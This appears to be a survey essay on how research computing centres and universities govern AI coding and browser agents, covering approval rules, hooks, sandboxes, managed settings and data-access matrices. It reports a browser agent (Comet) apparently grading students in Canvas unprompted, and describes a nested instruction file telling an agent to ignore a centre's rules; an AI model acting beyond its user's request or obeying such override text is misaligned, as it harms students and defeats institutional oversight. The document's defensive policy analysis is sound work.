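The rule keeps login credentials on a machine that the researcher can disconnect. This is sensible because a break-in at an online service could otherwise give the intruder access to LUMI under many users' names. The rule doesn't prevent outside models from choosing commands, since a workstation agent, like an online one, may use a model in the provider's cloud.

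The table compares these rules with what the same pages require or recommend about approval. TACC's page is the only one with a date.

| Centre | Where an agent may run | Approval of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Hutch | On the cluster, if it sends nothing outside | A person should submit and manage jobs |
| BriCS | User's own machine | User reviews and runs every command |
| TACC | Compute nodes | No rule |
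| Clemson | Compute nodes | User reviews actions before approving them |
| CWRU | Not on login nodes | No rule |
| Aalto | Separate login server | Recommends approval for commands and file changes |
| NERSC | Login nodes for light work | Full access without prompts only in an isolated environment |
| NCAR | Login nodes for light work | User approves commands |
| LUMI | LUMI or the user's workstation | Recommends agents that ask for confirmation |

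### What a rule about place leaves open

An agent can comply with a rule about where it runs and still work with almost no supervision. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), an Anthropic researcher describes starting Claude Code inside a Slurm job on a compute node, disconnecting, and occasionally checking its progress on his phone. TACC's rule on where agents run would allow this, but Arizona's policy would forbid it because the agent worked towards an accuracy target without anyone approving its steps.

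An agent can also operate a cluster without running on it. *Diamond Agent* cites limits on login-node use as one of the problems its design addresses. The agent runs on the user's own machine or another host. The supercomputers in its tests included TACC's Vista. After submitting a job, the agent can go inactive while a separate service monitors the job and wakes the agent when there is a result to act on. In two test workflows, the agent resumed after 37 and 84 minutes without checking the jobs in between.

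This design puts less load on login nodes than an agent that repeatedly polls the scheduler, but a person still isn't in charge of each step. It would also be hard to judge under LUMI's rule. The agent may run on the user's workstation, but if another organisation hosts the service that submits and retries the jobs, a system outside the user's control has access to the cluster.

Moving agents to compute nodes protects the login nodes, but the file system and the scheduler are still shared. On Harvard's cluster, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* found that people using agents searched directory trees about eight times as often as other users. Agents also sent the scheduler 1.7 times as many queries per job. Directory searches burden the metadata service wherever the agent runs. NCAR therefore tells users to keep their agents from searching at or above the top-level shared directories,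 and Aalto's suggested instructions have agents wait at least 15 seconds between checks on the queue.

One advantage of compute nodes that centres seldom mention is that jobs end. TACC's *User Services Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 6 May 2026, gives a limit of 48 hours with no extensions. Harvard's agent processes had a median age of 7.5 days, so many of them would have run several times longer than such a job allows. When a job ends, a researcher has to decide whether to start another session, unless the agent has permission to submit the next job itself.

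### What a ban gives up, and whether staff can enforce it

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* argues that banning agents would give up their benefits and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same shell, file system and scheduler as people. Arizona's ban is narrower because it allows supervised agents, but much of the benefit may come from not having to supervise them.

Mishra-Sharma's project shows what a researcher might lose. He wanted a new version of a program that cosmologists use to predict the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, but he lacked the expertise to write it in any reasonable time. Over a few days, Claude produced a version that agreed with an established program to within one per cent. The agent made elementary mistakes, and the result wasn't accurate enough in every case for production use. He estimates that the agent still did months or even years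 of work in days. His estimate needs some caution because Anthropic sells the agent, but he is open about the faults.

Safdar and Saadeldin provide a case without that commercial interest. Their agent submitted about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, running one experiment at a time. It raised accuracy on a standard image benchmark from about 70% to over 96%, although most of the gain came from its first change. The agent chose the experiments, wrote the code and decided which changes to keep, so its work almost exactly matches Arizona's first example of a prohibited workflow.

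This agent ran roughly two jobs a day, so it was unlikely to overload the scheduler. The researchers spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active periods, so they could probably have approved every job without much extra effort, though some jobs would have waited until morning. Approving every command and code change between jobs would have taken far more time. A rule that required approval for each job and confined the agent to one directory would have preserved much more of the agent's usefulness than Arizona's ban, while still guarding against the more serious accidents.

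A centre can answer the point about enforcement by arguing that a clear rule lets its staff act quickly. TACC lists "improper use of AI tools" among the usual reasons for losing access to the queue. It says its administrators support several thousand users and usually have no time to contact someone before suspending access. If staff had to find out what an agent was doing and whether its user was paying attention, the login node might fail before they finished.

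This reply works well for rules about where agents run. Staff who find a known harness running on a login node at TACC or Clemson don't need to know whether anyone approved its last command. The reply works much less well for Arizona's rule, because the approval happens inside the harness. The scheduler receives the same job request whether the researcher read it carefully, approved it without reading or never saw it. Staff would have to judge from patterns such as speed and repetition, which the permitted script in the search example could also produce. Because Arizona can act before knowing the user's intent, it could stop a search that its own policy allows.

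Even without the ban on autonomous operation, Arizona's web page lets staff stop an agent or job that appears likely to put the system, its data or other users at risk. The ban also lets them stop an agent that isn't causing trouble yet, which is when they are most likely to be wrong about whether anyone is supervising it.

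## Building the rules into the computing system

A computing centre can block certain commands even if it can't tell whether anyone is supervising an agent. This takes more work than publishing a rule, but it also covers users and agents that have never read the rule.

The Isambard-AI team set such a limit after its main file system ran short of inodes, the fixed number of records available for keeping track of files and directories. *Agentic Ops*, a set of slides by Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues dated 14 July 2026, reports that one user had accumulated about a billion files, averaging 60 kilobytes. Several other projects had more than 100 million. The team imposed inode quotas "that actually worked", wrote a tutorial on packing small files together and asked users to delete what they could. The slides describe a user who didn't know that the number of files mattered and didn't really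 care, and they don't attribute the files to an agent. A quota works even when the user doesn't know or care about the problem.

In *Hello Computer*, Geoffrey Lentner (2026) of Purdue's computing centre argues that agents mostly make familiar accidents happen faster, so centres should strengthen their existing protections rather than invent new ones. For example, quotas and limits on the number of jobs stop an agent from using up an allocation overnight.

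His answer for accidental deletion is less convincing. He lists confirmation prompts and root-squash, a setting that stops an administrator of one machine from having administrator powers over shared files. Root-squash doesn't stop an agent from deleting files that its user is allowed to delete, so only the prompts protect against that. The University of Southern California (USC) has built something that addresses this problem more directly.

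### Three layers at USC

USC's computing centre, CARC, offers Claude Code and Codex with a safety layer on its two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour. Users don't have to install or switch on anything. CARC calls the layer a harness, but it is a set of additions to the tools' existing harnesses.

The first layer is a file of cluster rules that the model reads in every session. It covers the file systems and their quotas, the difference between login and compute nodes, how to check a Slurm account before submitting a job, and which files to leave alone. CARC calls the file guidance rather than "a hard stop".

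The second is a fixed list of permissions. The agent may never read the user's private SSH keys or write to system files, and it must ask before taking certain other actions. CARC also turns off the mode that skips all prompts. Root, the administrator account, owns the files with these settings, so users can't loosen the settings in the supported programs.

The third is a hook, a small script that runs before each shell command or file action the agent proposes. It checks the command or path, then blocks the action, allows it or asks the user, and records the decision in an audit log. The hook handles rules that depend on circumstances, which a fixed list can't express. For instance, a large computation is normal on a compute node but wrong on a login node.

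### Four commands

Suppose a researcher on a USC login node asks an agent to get a simulation running and to clear out old results.

The agent first tries to start the simulation with `mpirun`, which runs a program in parallel. The hook blocks the command because `mpirun` belongs on a compute node, and sends the agent a message to move the work into a Slurm job.

The agent then tries to run `python script.py` to test the input files. The command doesn't show whether the script will take a second or an hour, so the hook prompts the researcher, who can allow a quick test with one confirmation.

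Next the agent writes a job script. Before the agent submits it to the scheduler with `sbatch`, the researcher sees the script and can check which account it charges, which group of nodes it will use and how many resources it requests.

Finally, the agent tries to delete another research group's directory of old results under `/project2`. The hook blocks this even if the Unix permissions allow it, perhaps because someone left the directory open to everyone.

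In this last case the agent can do less than its user. The researcher could still type the same deletion at the command line, because the hook checks only what the agent proposes. The hook also can't check what a program does once it is running. If the researcher approves `python script.py` and the script deletes the other group's files, the hook has no separate deletion command to inspect.

### Tests, and copies the centre doesn't control

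CARC first tested the hook with an automated program, which fed it hundreds of made-up tool calls without executing them and confirmed that it blocked, queried or allowed each one as intended. Then, during a maintenance window, staff ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules based on the results.

This is more testing than most centres describe for their rules on agents. The tests show that the hook handles the cases its designers thought of, but CARC does not report how many live scenarios went wrong at first. Staff also used those scenarios to tune the rules, which makes the results weaker evidence of how the hook would handle commands nobody anticipated.

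CARC acknowledges the larger limitation that users can install their own copy of an agent. It notes that a firm boundary across the whole cluster would also need network and credential controls.

How far an institution's settings apply to a user's private copy of an agent depends on the program. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, Claude Code on Linux looks for the institution's settings in a fixed system directory, so they should still apply to an ordinary copy in a user's home directory. They don't apply to other tools. Users can also add their own permissions unless the institution uses a further setting to prevent it. NERSC explains that Claude Code checks prohibitions first, then rules that require a prompt, then permissions. A user therefore can't cancel one of the centre's prompts by adding a permission, but can pre-approve a command that the centre's rules don't mention.

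Administrators can make a similar mistake with Codex by setting permission rules as managed defaults, which would let any user switch them off for a session. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, users can change these defaults until Codex next starts, but they can't override requirements. CARC puts its permission rules in the requirements file.

On its page of 6 May 2026, the University of Utah's CHPC asks people who installed Claude Code themselves to use the centre's version instead, because it is adding safeguards to that version. CHPC says its upcoming policies will "likely mandate" this. In *Coding Agents at CHPC*, Claridge says the centre's versions include "execution guardrails" and skills for tasks such as diagnosing failed jobs. Agent extensions that users install in their code editors don't use those skills.

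Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, tried central settings for agent harnesses and dropped them. *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the centre used to publish a settings file for each of five harnesses and described the files as deployed and enforced on its clusters. After "review and testing", it concluded that a system-wide file doesn't reliably control a harness that users install and configure themselves, and it now leaves permissions to the user.

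Purdue's RCAC doesn't say which of the five harnesses failed to comply. Its experience is still a warning for USC, although USC supports two harnesses and supplies its safety layer with them. RCAC was trying to govern five that its users had installed on their own.

### Five controls compared

In *YOL-No* (Ross 2026), a talk on 12 June, Ian Ross of CHTC in Wisconsin compared five ways to control agents on its login nodes. He was worried about agents that exhaust a node's resources, expose credentials, break things in surprising ways, or submit 10,000 separate jobs because the user said "run at scale".

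| Control | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on processor, memory and disk use | Users can't opt out; work with any agent | Blunt and painful to tune; agents find workarounds; users run into unexpected problems |
| Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` | Guide the agent before it acts, much like good documentation | Agents look for different files and may not obey them; users can override them |
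| Vetted skills and MCP servers | Pass on local knowledge; reduce invented options; offer a good way to do a task | Users must adopt them; skills go out of date; MCP servers need upkeep; other tasks aren't covered |
| User education | Builds lasting habits | Slow; hard to reach everyone; agents don't read the policy |
| A controlled entry point | The centre controls the environment and keeps users apart | Users want their own tools; the centre must build and run it |

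One of the skills uses a researcher's Python code to create a software container and a job file that follow CHTC's recommended practice. For the controlled entry point, Ross suggests a web portal where the centre has already set up the harness and connected it to models on local or shared academic machines.

He also shows that an instruction file is easy to undermine. He creates a subdirectory with its own `CLAUDE.md`, which tells the agent to ignore the file above it and to address him in iambic pentameter. A researcher could undermine a centre's file by accident, since project instructions can easily conflict with it.

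### Do guardrails make users careless?

Ross argues that all five controls give users a false sense of security, because people who have guardrails stop thinking about the risks. A user whose agent isn't blocked may take this as permission ("It didn't hit my quota, so it must be ok!"), and one who uses a skill from CHTC may assume the skill can't be wrong. He considers the erosion of personal responsibility one of the largest risks of AI in general.

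Ross gives no measurements for this argument about how people behave, but Purdue's history gives it some support. In August 2026, RCAC's acceptable-use page still described its published settings as denying "the most dangerous operations outright". Anyone who relied on that description may have had less protection than they thought.

But the argument is much stronger against advice that looks like protection than against limits the system enforces. A quota that stops a user at ten million files protects the file system even if the user isn't thinking. USC's block on deleting another group's data works the same way. It most benefits colleagues who never chose to run an agent, and the safety of their data shouldn't depend on whether the person who did was paying attention.

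A guardrail can also help an agent correct the mistake it blocks. When USC's hook stops `mpirun` on a login node, it tells the agent where to run the job so the agent can continue there. Education might teach the researcher the same thing, but only once they receive it, and it wouldn't reach the agent.

Relying on written instructions instead has a poor record. Safdar and Saadeldin, for example, needed a script to keep their agent from training models on a login node. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), which describes an AI assistant built and tested with scientists using a computing cluster, also judges programmable hooks more reliable than an instruction file. The study did not measure this, because the assistant's harness didn't yet support hooks. It recommends using hooks alongside written instructions and asking for human approval only for sensitive actions.

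OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes requirements that the company's own staff can't override. It also describes rules that let Codex run routine commands without asking, such as viewing proposed code changes, while riskier commands need review or are blocked.

Ross's objection still applies to actions that a system neither blocks nor queries. No centre can list every harmful command, and users who know that some checks exist may well pay less attention to the commands that aren't covered. A centre can reduce this effect by telling users what its checks miss, as CARC does about private copies.

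Ross's answer is "a mixture of all these things", including guardrails. He drew two pyramids of controls, one with hard limits at the base and one with user education at the base, and kept the controlled entry point separate. Hard limits belong at the base when the aim is to protect other users, because education can't stop a process that is already overloading a login node.

### A sandbox and an approval prompt do different jobs

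NERSC distinguishes two safeguards that people often confuse. A sandbox determines what an agent can technically do, while an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Some of the disagreement about guardrails comes from treating all safeguards as the same.

Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests with `make test`, and the tests include an old clean-up step that deletes a directory outside the project. The approval prompt shows only `make test`, so the researcher reasonably approves it, and the directory is deleted. A sandbox that allows writing only inside the project would block the deletion, whatever the researcher had approved.

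A sandbox works only if its limits also apply to every program that the agent's commands start. NERSC warns that a sandbox is otherwise much weaker than it appears. Submitted jobs are harder to contain because the scheduler starts them on another machine, outside the login node's sandbox. An agent that can submit jobs freely can therefore bypass its sandbox unintentionally, which is a good reason to keep a confirmation prompt on `sbatch` even when the sandbox is sound.

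NERSC describes three common modes. In read-only mode an agent can inspect files but not change them. In workspace-write mode, which NERSC recommends on Perlmutter, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside one directory. Full-access mode removes the technical limits.

NERSC advises users who want to give an agent full access without approval prompts to run it in a container with no network connection and with shared project data mounted read-only. An agent inside such a container could not reach a cloud model, so users of Claude Code or Codex would need to keep the harness outside the container and run only its commands inside.

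Users also have to check which protections they have. NERSC's instructions for Claude Code list three separate mechanisms: permission modes, permission rules for particular commands, and an optional sandbox that the operating system enforces on shell commands. In its default mode, Claude Code prompts users before doing anything that modifies the system, but users have to turn on the sandbox themselves.

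Purdue's experience shows that advice about containers doesn't transfer easily between centres. RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* warns that containers don't isolate an agent on Purdue's clusters. RCAC configures Apptainer, container software common on research clusters, to make the user's home directory and scratch space available inside every container, so an agent in the container can change or delete the real files. The sandboxes built into harnesses are also often unavailable on shared login nodes, so RCAC tells users to treat approval settings as their main control.

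Aalto Scientific Computing also uses Apptainer, but offers a tool that starts an agent in a container with restricted access. The difference is which directories the container can reach. Aalto's advice to "test what is actually blocked" is right, and the test takes a few minutes with a directory of files nobody needs.

### Which shared files bind an agent

Several centres publish files for agents to read, but publishing a file does not in itself enforce the rules in it. In the table, a file "binds" if the harness enforces it whatever the model does, and "advises" if the model only reads it as text.

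| Institution | What it supplies | How the agent gets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC (CARC) | Permission rules and a hook | Already installed | Binds in the supported programs |
| Purdue (RCAC) | Context files for each cluster | User connects the harness to them | Advises |
| NCAR | Example `AGENTS.md` | User copies it into a project | Advises |
| Aalto | Example rules for the cluster and for projects | User copies them into the agent's settings | Advises |
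| US ATLAS facility at Chicago | Managed settings | Already installed | Binds Claude Code |
| US ATLAS facility at Chicago | `CLAUDE.md` | Claude Code loads it automatically | Advises |

RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* gives the files for Purdue's Gautschi cluster, which are an example of careful advice. Each rule states a fact, the correct command, something the agent must not do, and the reason. Because storage quotas change, the files give the agent a command to look them up instead of listing them. They also rule out specific mistakes, such as requesting a group of nodes called `a10`, which Gautschi doesn't have.

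None of the harnesses reads the files on its own, according to the October 2026 instructions in RCAC's *Shared Context*, although Lentner had described this context as something "every agent inherits" before it runs a command. Users must connect their harness once on each cluster, and the method differs by harness. A user of Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, has to add a rule telling the agent to open the file, because Warp can't load it from a remote machine.

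NCAR's example file is similar, and much of it concerns the file system. For instance, it includes a note that one search command is efficient on NCAR's scratch storage but doesn't apply to its home directories. It also includes an instruction for the agent to show the user every job script and wait for approval. NCAR's rule against automatic approval applies to the user, and nothing in the example file enforces it.

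Aalto's examples go further in a few places. For instance, the agent shouldn't run Git commands, but should suggest them for the user to run in another terminal. Aalto says that configuring an agent "does not make it safe by itself". It also warns that skills can contain malicious instructions, so users should read every line of a skill, including its scripts, before adding it.

The US ATLAS facility at the University of Chicago, which serves American physicists working on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, makes the strongest claim of the four. UChicago AF (2026) sums up the purpose of the facility's managed settings as "The facility, not the user, decides what an agent may do here." Users install their own harness, but the facility has distributed these settings to its four login machines since 19 May 2026.

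The settings in its slides don't support that claim very well. They list commands that the agent may run without asking and give some details of the local environment, but they forbid nothing. One entry covers `condor_submit`, so an agent there can submit jobs without the approval that an agent at USC needs. Another covers every command that begins with `pixi`, a package manager that can also download and start programs. The facility could add prohibitions to the same file, and Claude Code would enforce them, but according to Anthropic's documentation they would not affect agents in other harnesses.

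The facility's other file, a `CLAUDE.md` that loads in every Claude Code session, probably does more good than the settings. It tells the agent that home directories hold 100 gigabytes and the data area 5 terabytes, so the agent can put large results in the data area instead of filling someone's home directory. The facility's staff learned the value of such context when their own monitoring agents confidently recommended ways to tune Lustre, a file system the cluster doesn't use. US ATLAS offers physicists further skills as optional plugins, described in its *AI tools for USATLAS analysis*.

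Files like these prevent mistakes that come from ignorance, which may be most of those agents make on an unfamiliar cluster. They can't stop an agent that misreads or disregards them. Gilham and colleagues considered making agents on Isambard load the centre's skills automatically, but found no standard way to do it and wondered whether users would get around them anyway. The Chicago facility is still deciding how to sandbox agents. It isolates some in Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and suggests bubblewrap, a lighter Linux sandbox, for facilities without Kubernetes.

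## Approving tools and deciding which systems agents may enter

University staff and researchers also want agents to work in email, student records and payroll. A hook has few shell commands to check there, because the agent clicks buttons in a browser or exchanges data with another online service. The harm is also different, because an agent might change a grade or send a student's record to an outside company, and restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak. Universities therefore focus less on individual commands and more on which AI tools people use and which data those tools can reach.

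Wharton's undated guidelines go furthest into how this could work, although they leave out agents that work locally without reaching several systems.

### A separate way in for agents

People at the University of Pennsylvania log in to university systems with an account called PennKey. The browser then keeps a session open, and an agent that controls the browser can use that session and appear to the system as the user. The university's Wharton School calls this imitating the user, and considers it a risk to users as well as to systems.

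Wharton proposes a policy that would let people use agents only "through mechanisms explicitly intended and documented to support that access" and would state that a PennKey session is not such a mechanism. Anyone caught giving an agent a session would lose access to the system concerned, at least until staff had decided how to fix the problem. Wharton would prefer Penn to adopt the ban, because PennKey covers the whole university and a Wharton rule would bind only Wharton's people.

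The documented mechanism would normally be an MCP server attached to the destination system, the system that holds the data or carries out the action. Each destination system would have its own rules for agents and could be closed to them entirely. Some would have to be closed, for instance because a data use agreement forbids AI access. Where agents are allowed, they should have a separate route from the one people use, with a limited set of functions. An agent would never have more permissions than its user, and its access would end when the user's did.

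Wharton also wants users to authorise access for one task, or for each privileged action, and only for as long as the work takes. For example, an agent that summarises midterm grades for an instructor in October shouldn't still be able to open the gradebook in June. If a system can't set a narrow time limit, users and administrators need a known way to revoke the permission.

Workday, the personnel and payroll system, already makes people log in again even if they have an open session, so an agent that has taken over the browser can't get in without the user's help. Wharton would require this second login for every system that holds the most sensitive data.

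### Student grades in the data matrix

The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Risk Classification* sorts data into Low, Moderate and High. Student education records are Moderate, while salaries and disciplinary records are High. Wharton splits the Moderate class in two, and the more sensitive part contains personally identifiable information or records protected by FERPA, the US law on the privacy of student records.

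Wharton's matrix then sets out which data a destination system's MCP server may expose to each type of agent account:

| Agent account | Low | Moderate | Moderate with PII or FERPA data | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protected Penn account | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited, provisionally | Prohibited |
| Protected account that retains no data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

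Suppose an instructor wants an agent to read the gradebook in Canvas, the university's online course system, and list the students who may fail. Grades are FERPA data, so the third column applies. The instructor can't use a personal subscription. The instructor also can't use a protected Penn account that keeps its chat history, because the provider would still have a copy of the grades after Penn had deleted its own. This second prohibition is provisional because it depends on whether Penn needs to be able to erase a person's data on request during the provider's retention period.

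An account that retains nothing would be acceptable, but Wharton also wants the request to come from an authorised user on a sufficiently controlled device or service, and wants staff to be able to cut off access to all the connected systems at once. If the instructor also asked the agent to look up a teaching assistant's salary, no account would be acceptable under the last column.

The matrix addresses leaks better than mistakes. Listing grades and changing them fall under the same rule because they involve the same data, although a wrong change could do a student far more harm. Wharton relies on its other recommendations to limit mistakes. The MCP server could offer a function for reading grades and none for editing them, and the agent should have to show the user each action for approval. Some tools let the language model decide which actions need a person's consent. Wharton considers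 that insufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk.

Email is harder to classify. Penn counts internal email as Moderate only if it contains no High data, and a department chair's mailbox probably holds student complaints, performance reviews and perhaps a medical note. Wharton says an agent account should have the controls for any data it may reach, "intentionally or in a failure state". By that standard, a mailbox belongs in the same class as its most sensitive message, so no account in the matrix could open the chair's mailbox.

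### What Wharton requires now

The session ban, the separate route for agents and the matrix are not yet binding. Wharton's *Policies, Standards, and Guidelines*, modified on 7 October 2026, lists the agent guidelines among "recommended best practices", separately from the school's policies and standards.

Wharton's undated page *Generative AI* requires anyone who wants to connect an AI service to a university system to have an approved enterprise tool and a review by the school's computing and security offices. It also prohibits using confidential university data in personal AI accounts.

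Individual tools have their own limits, and these change the answer for grades. ChatGPT Edu is the version of ChatGPT that Penn provides under contract. Wharton's *OpenAI*, which is undated but describes changes from July 2026, allows FERPA data in ChatGPT Edu after a security review of the whole project. But it approves the product's two agent modes only for data without PII or student records. These modes are Codex, which Wharton further restricts to code, and Work, which carries out multi-step office tasks. After a review, the instructor could paste the grades into an ordinary chat, but would have to go back to the security office before sending an agent to fetch them.

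Penn's central IT group has also disabled the connector between ChatGPT and Microsoft 365, which includes the university's email. Separate, undated guidance from Wharton bars coding assistants from student systems, FERPA data and any unattended action.

### Accountable for a choice they can't judge

Wharton's training plans add to the conflict between holding users accountable and doubting that they can choose the right controls. The training should tell people that they "won't have enough information" to judge whether a product or connection is suitable for data classified above Low. Using university resources from an AI tool without a PennKey login is inappropriate, but having a login doesn't mean that the access is authorised.

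Permissions also change. Wharton's undated list of AI tools describes Codex on a user's own machine as disabled by default, and requires users to promise in writing to follow the security rules before they can use it. The list seems to predate the Wharton page that opens Codex to everyone in the ChatGPT Edu workspace. Even a careful reader of only one of the two would misunderstand who may use Codex.

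Wharton's answer is a "virtuous path", an approved configuration with clear instructions that the school would review quarterly or annually. This partly resolves the tension. It is fair to hold users accountable for departing from the approved configuration, since they can see when they are doing so. But they can't see whether an approved MCP server exposes more of the gradebook than its documentation states. If an agent leaked grades through that fault, the user would have made no mistake that training could have prevented, yet Wharton assumes accountability without making an exception for such cases.

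The path also has gaps. With the Microsoft 365 connector off, an agent can most easily reach a Penn mailbox through the user's logged-in browser, which the proposed policy forbids. The ban on using logged-in sessions will be much easier to follow once people have another way to give agents access.

Students are a further difficulty because they mostly use their own computers, where Wharton can't control the software. Wharton accepts that it will probably have to allow these computers to connect to systems such as Canvas, even though agents may be running on them. Much therefore depends on telling students that agents may not use a PennKey session and that there will be consequences for breaking this rule.

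### Off until someone approves it

Under the University of Missouri's *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, modified on 7 May 2026, faculty and staff should not enable agent features unless the institution has explicitly approved them. A person must review any action an AI tool suggests before it is carried out. The approved tools are the institutional versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

It is unclear how firm Missouri's refusal is. The university compares using an agent to giving another person or system access to act for you, and says that "doing so" breaks its acceptable-use policy. It then asks people to use unapproved agent features "with extreme caution", which suggests that some use is allowed. RCAC at Purdue takes nearly the opposite view of agents. It treats an agent's commands as the user's own, so users may give an agent access but are responsible for what it does.

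The University of Missouri's *AI Agents*, an undated page for teaching staff, tells people not to open Canvas with an unapproved agentic browser (a web browser with a built-in agent) and to consult the IT division before using such tools with a university account. One reason is that the agent may pick up restricted information such as the class roster. The page also relays a report that one of these browsers, Comet, logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. The report is second-hand, but it describes a failure that a rule about data classes would not prevent, because the instructor was entitled to see those grades.

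The University of Kansas has a narrower version of Wharton's session ban. Its June 2026 advisory, *AI Agents*, tells people not to let agents control active sessions in critical systems, including clinical, personnel, finance and research systems. It recommends Microsoft's Copilot Studio for agent work and says IT staff should review custom agents before anyone deploys them. It also says units that want to automate official work, such as grading or admissions, should go through a documented review.

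The advisory is a little hard for researchers to apply. It explicitly covers Claude Code and accepts agents in "controlled research environments", but a cluster login is arguably an active session in a research system.

Since 7 May 2026, the University of Helsinki (2026) has prohibited OpenClaw, an agent that people run for themselves, and "similar personal autonomous agent platforms" on the devices it manages. Staff can enforce such a ban fairly easily on those devices, but it doesn't cover a researcher's own laptop, and someone has to decide which later products count as similar.

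### Classifying the tool by what it can do

A product's name is a poor guide to what it can do when it has several modes. In July 2026, according to Wharton, OpenAI merged its desktop programs into a single app with chat, Work and Codex, and existing copies of the Codex app updated automatically. A program people had installed for coding could then also produce spreadsheets and connect to other services.

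The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026), modified on 18 June, avoids this problem by classifying tools by their capabilities:

| Tier | What the AI can do | Human approval | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | Answer questions and generate content | Reads and recommends only | Light |
| 2. Assisted enterprise | Recommend actions inside existing software, with limited automation | Required | Information access |
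| 3. Agentic operational | Use tools and carry out workflows, with some autonomy | Required, with limited autonomous actions | Action |
| 4. Autonomous institutional | Coordinate work across several university systems and trigger decisions | Acts autonomously | Action, plus executive review |

Under this scheme, the merged app would be in the first tier for ordinary chat and the third for Work or Codex. St. Thomas expects tools to change tier when someone enables new functions, and it bases its decisions on those functions as well as the product's name. It doesn't explain what "action governance" consists of, so users can see from the tiers how seriously the university takes a tool, but not what to do next.

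Tiers of autonomy also make up for the main weakness of Wharton's matrix, which is that it treats reading a grade and changing it alike. But the tiers don't account for what the agent can access, and an agent that can act on its own is much more worrying with payroll than with public web pages. An institution therefore needs both scales. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* combines them in its risk tiers for agents, which take account of the sensitivity of the data, the agent's actions and autonomy, and its influence on decisions.

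The University of Minnesota reviews particular uses as well as tools. Its undated page *Artificial Intelligence* requires the security office to review a use whenever a vendor has access to university data, and again if the use changes significantly. The office must also review the product whenever it changes, particularly when there is a new model version. This is sensible because an update can give an agent new tools or alter how it behaves. But vendors release models several times a year and can update a cloud service without asking the university. Unless the vendor gives notice, people will be using the new version before the review begins.

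### Who watches the agent

The University of Vermont leaves more of the judgement to users. Its *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated on 31 August 2026 and marked as an early release, treats an agent's actions as the user's own. People must use approved tools and university-managed accounts. They should then work through seven questions, including which data the agent can reach, whether it needs that much access and what could go wrong if it misunderstands the task.

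These are good questions, but Wharton thinks a typical user can't answer several of them across multiple systems. A lecturer can say whether an agent needs the gradebook, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a connector to the gradebook also opens students' disability records. The University of Vermont gives some technical help by publishing managed settings for Claude Code. Its *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, also from 31 August, forbids unsupervised actions that involve sensitive data, money or changes to systems.

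A binding policy at Millersville University, a public university in Pennsylvania, puts more of the burden on the institution. *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 December 2025 and has an additional section on agents. Every deployment must have a sponsoring academic or administrative unit and a designated human supervisor. Every agent must have activity logs and a way for a person to stop it immediately.

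The amount of review depends on the risk. The people who run a scheduling assistant only have to tell the IT department, which adds it to an inventory. An advising bot with access to limited data needs departmental review. A system that influences grades, financial aid, admissions or employment needs a formal review by the offices for IT security, data governance and risk management. A person must also verify any significant academic, financial or employment decision before it takes effect.

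Millersville calls this "shared accountability". Individuals are still accountable for actions that AI informs, but the sponsoring unit is accountable for the safe operation of its agents. Of these campus rules, this one departs most clearly from holding only the user accountable. The policy's examples are mostly shared services such as bots, and it fits a researcher's own agent awkwardly. Read literally, its definition covers anyone who runs Claude Code on a multi-step task, so that person would need a sponsoring unit.

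### Rules that leave room for later ones

Several universities have tried to write rules that will stay current as AI tools change. The University of Guelph, in Canada, replaced a November 2024 text that dealt only with generative AI with its *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), approved on 23 June. The new guideline covers all AI, links its advice to data classification and adds a section on agents. Guelph intends to update that section, and a table of permitted and unauthorised uses, as new cases arise.

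Wharton suggests a similar division as an alternative to putting the session ban directly into policy. A short binding policy would require people to follow separate agent guidelines, which staff could revise without amending the policy.

The University of Kentucky's draft *Information Technology Resources, Information Security and Privacy* (2026), dated 30 October 2026, takes this approach almost to its limit. It contains no rules for agents and would have the chief information officer set policies on many kinds of access, including "access by other computing systems and artificial intelligence". That gives the university plenty of flexibility, but users won't know what they may do until the officer writes the policies.

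*AI Governance and Responsible Use* (2026), from Lander University in South Carolina, is also a draft. It was revised on 16 June, and the university's board has not yet reviewed it. The draft doesn't mention agents, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include them. Most of it concerns how people obtain tools. IT staff would keep a list of approved tools and the data each may handle. A request for a licence would go first to the supervisor, dean or vice president and then to IT. A new system with effects across the university would need the cabinet's approval before IT looked at it.

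The instructor who wants an agent to work on grades would face quite different conditions at these universities:

| University | Date and status | What the instructor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 7 May 2026, guidance | Explicit approval of the agent feature; human review before each action |
| Kansas | June 2026, advisory | A documented review |
| Minnesota | Undated web page | A security review of the vendor and the use, repeated after changes |
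| Vermont | 31 August 2026, early release | Explicit approval to use student records; supervision |
| St. Thomas | 18 June 2026, overview of tiers | Third-tier governance |
| Millersville | 1 December 2025, binding policy | Review by three offices; a sponsor and a supervisor; human verification |
| Lander | 16 June 2026, provisional draft | A service that IT has reviewed and the university has acquired |

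### Central approval and the time it takes

If users can't judge an agent tool themselves, someone who can should do it for them. A security office can find out how long a provider keeps data, check the contract and test what a connector exposes, and one review can serve thousands of people. The office can also get terms that individuals can't. For example, Wharton's matrix allows grades to be used only with an account that retains no data, which a lecturer with a personal Claude Code subscription can't arrange.

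The usual objection to requiring approval is that it takes too long, so people who need an agent now will pay for one themselves. Their work then goes through personal accounts, where the university has no contract with the provider and no control over data retention.

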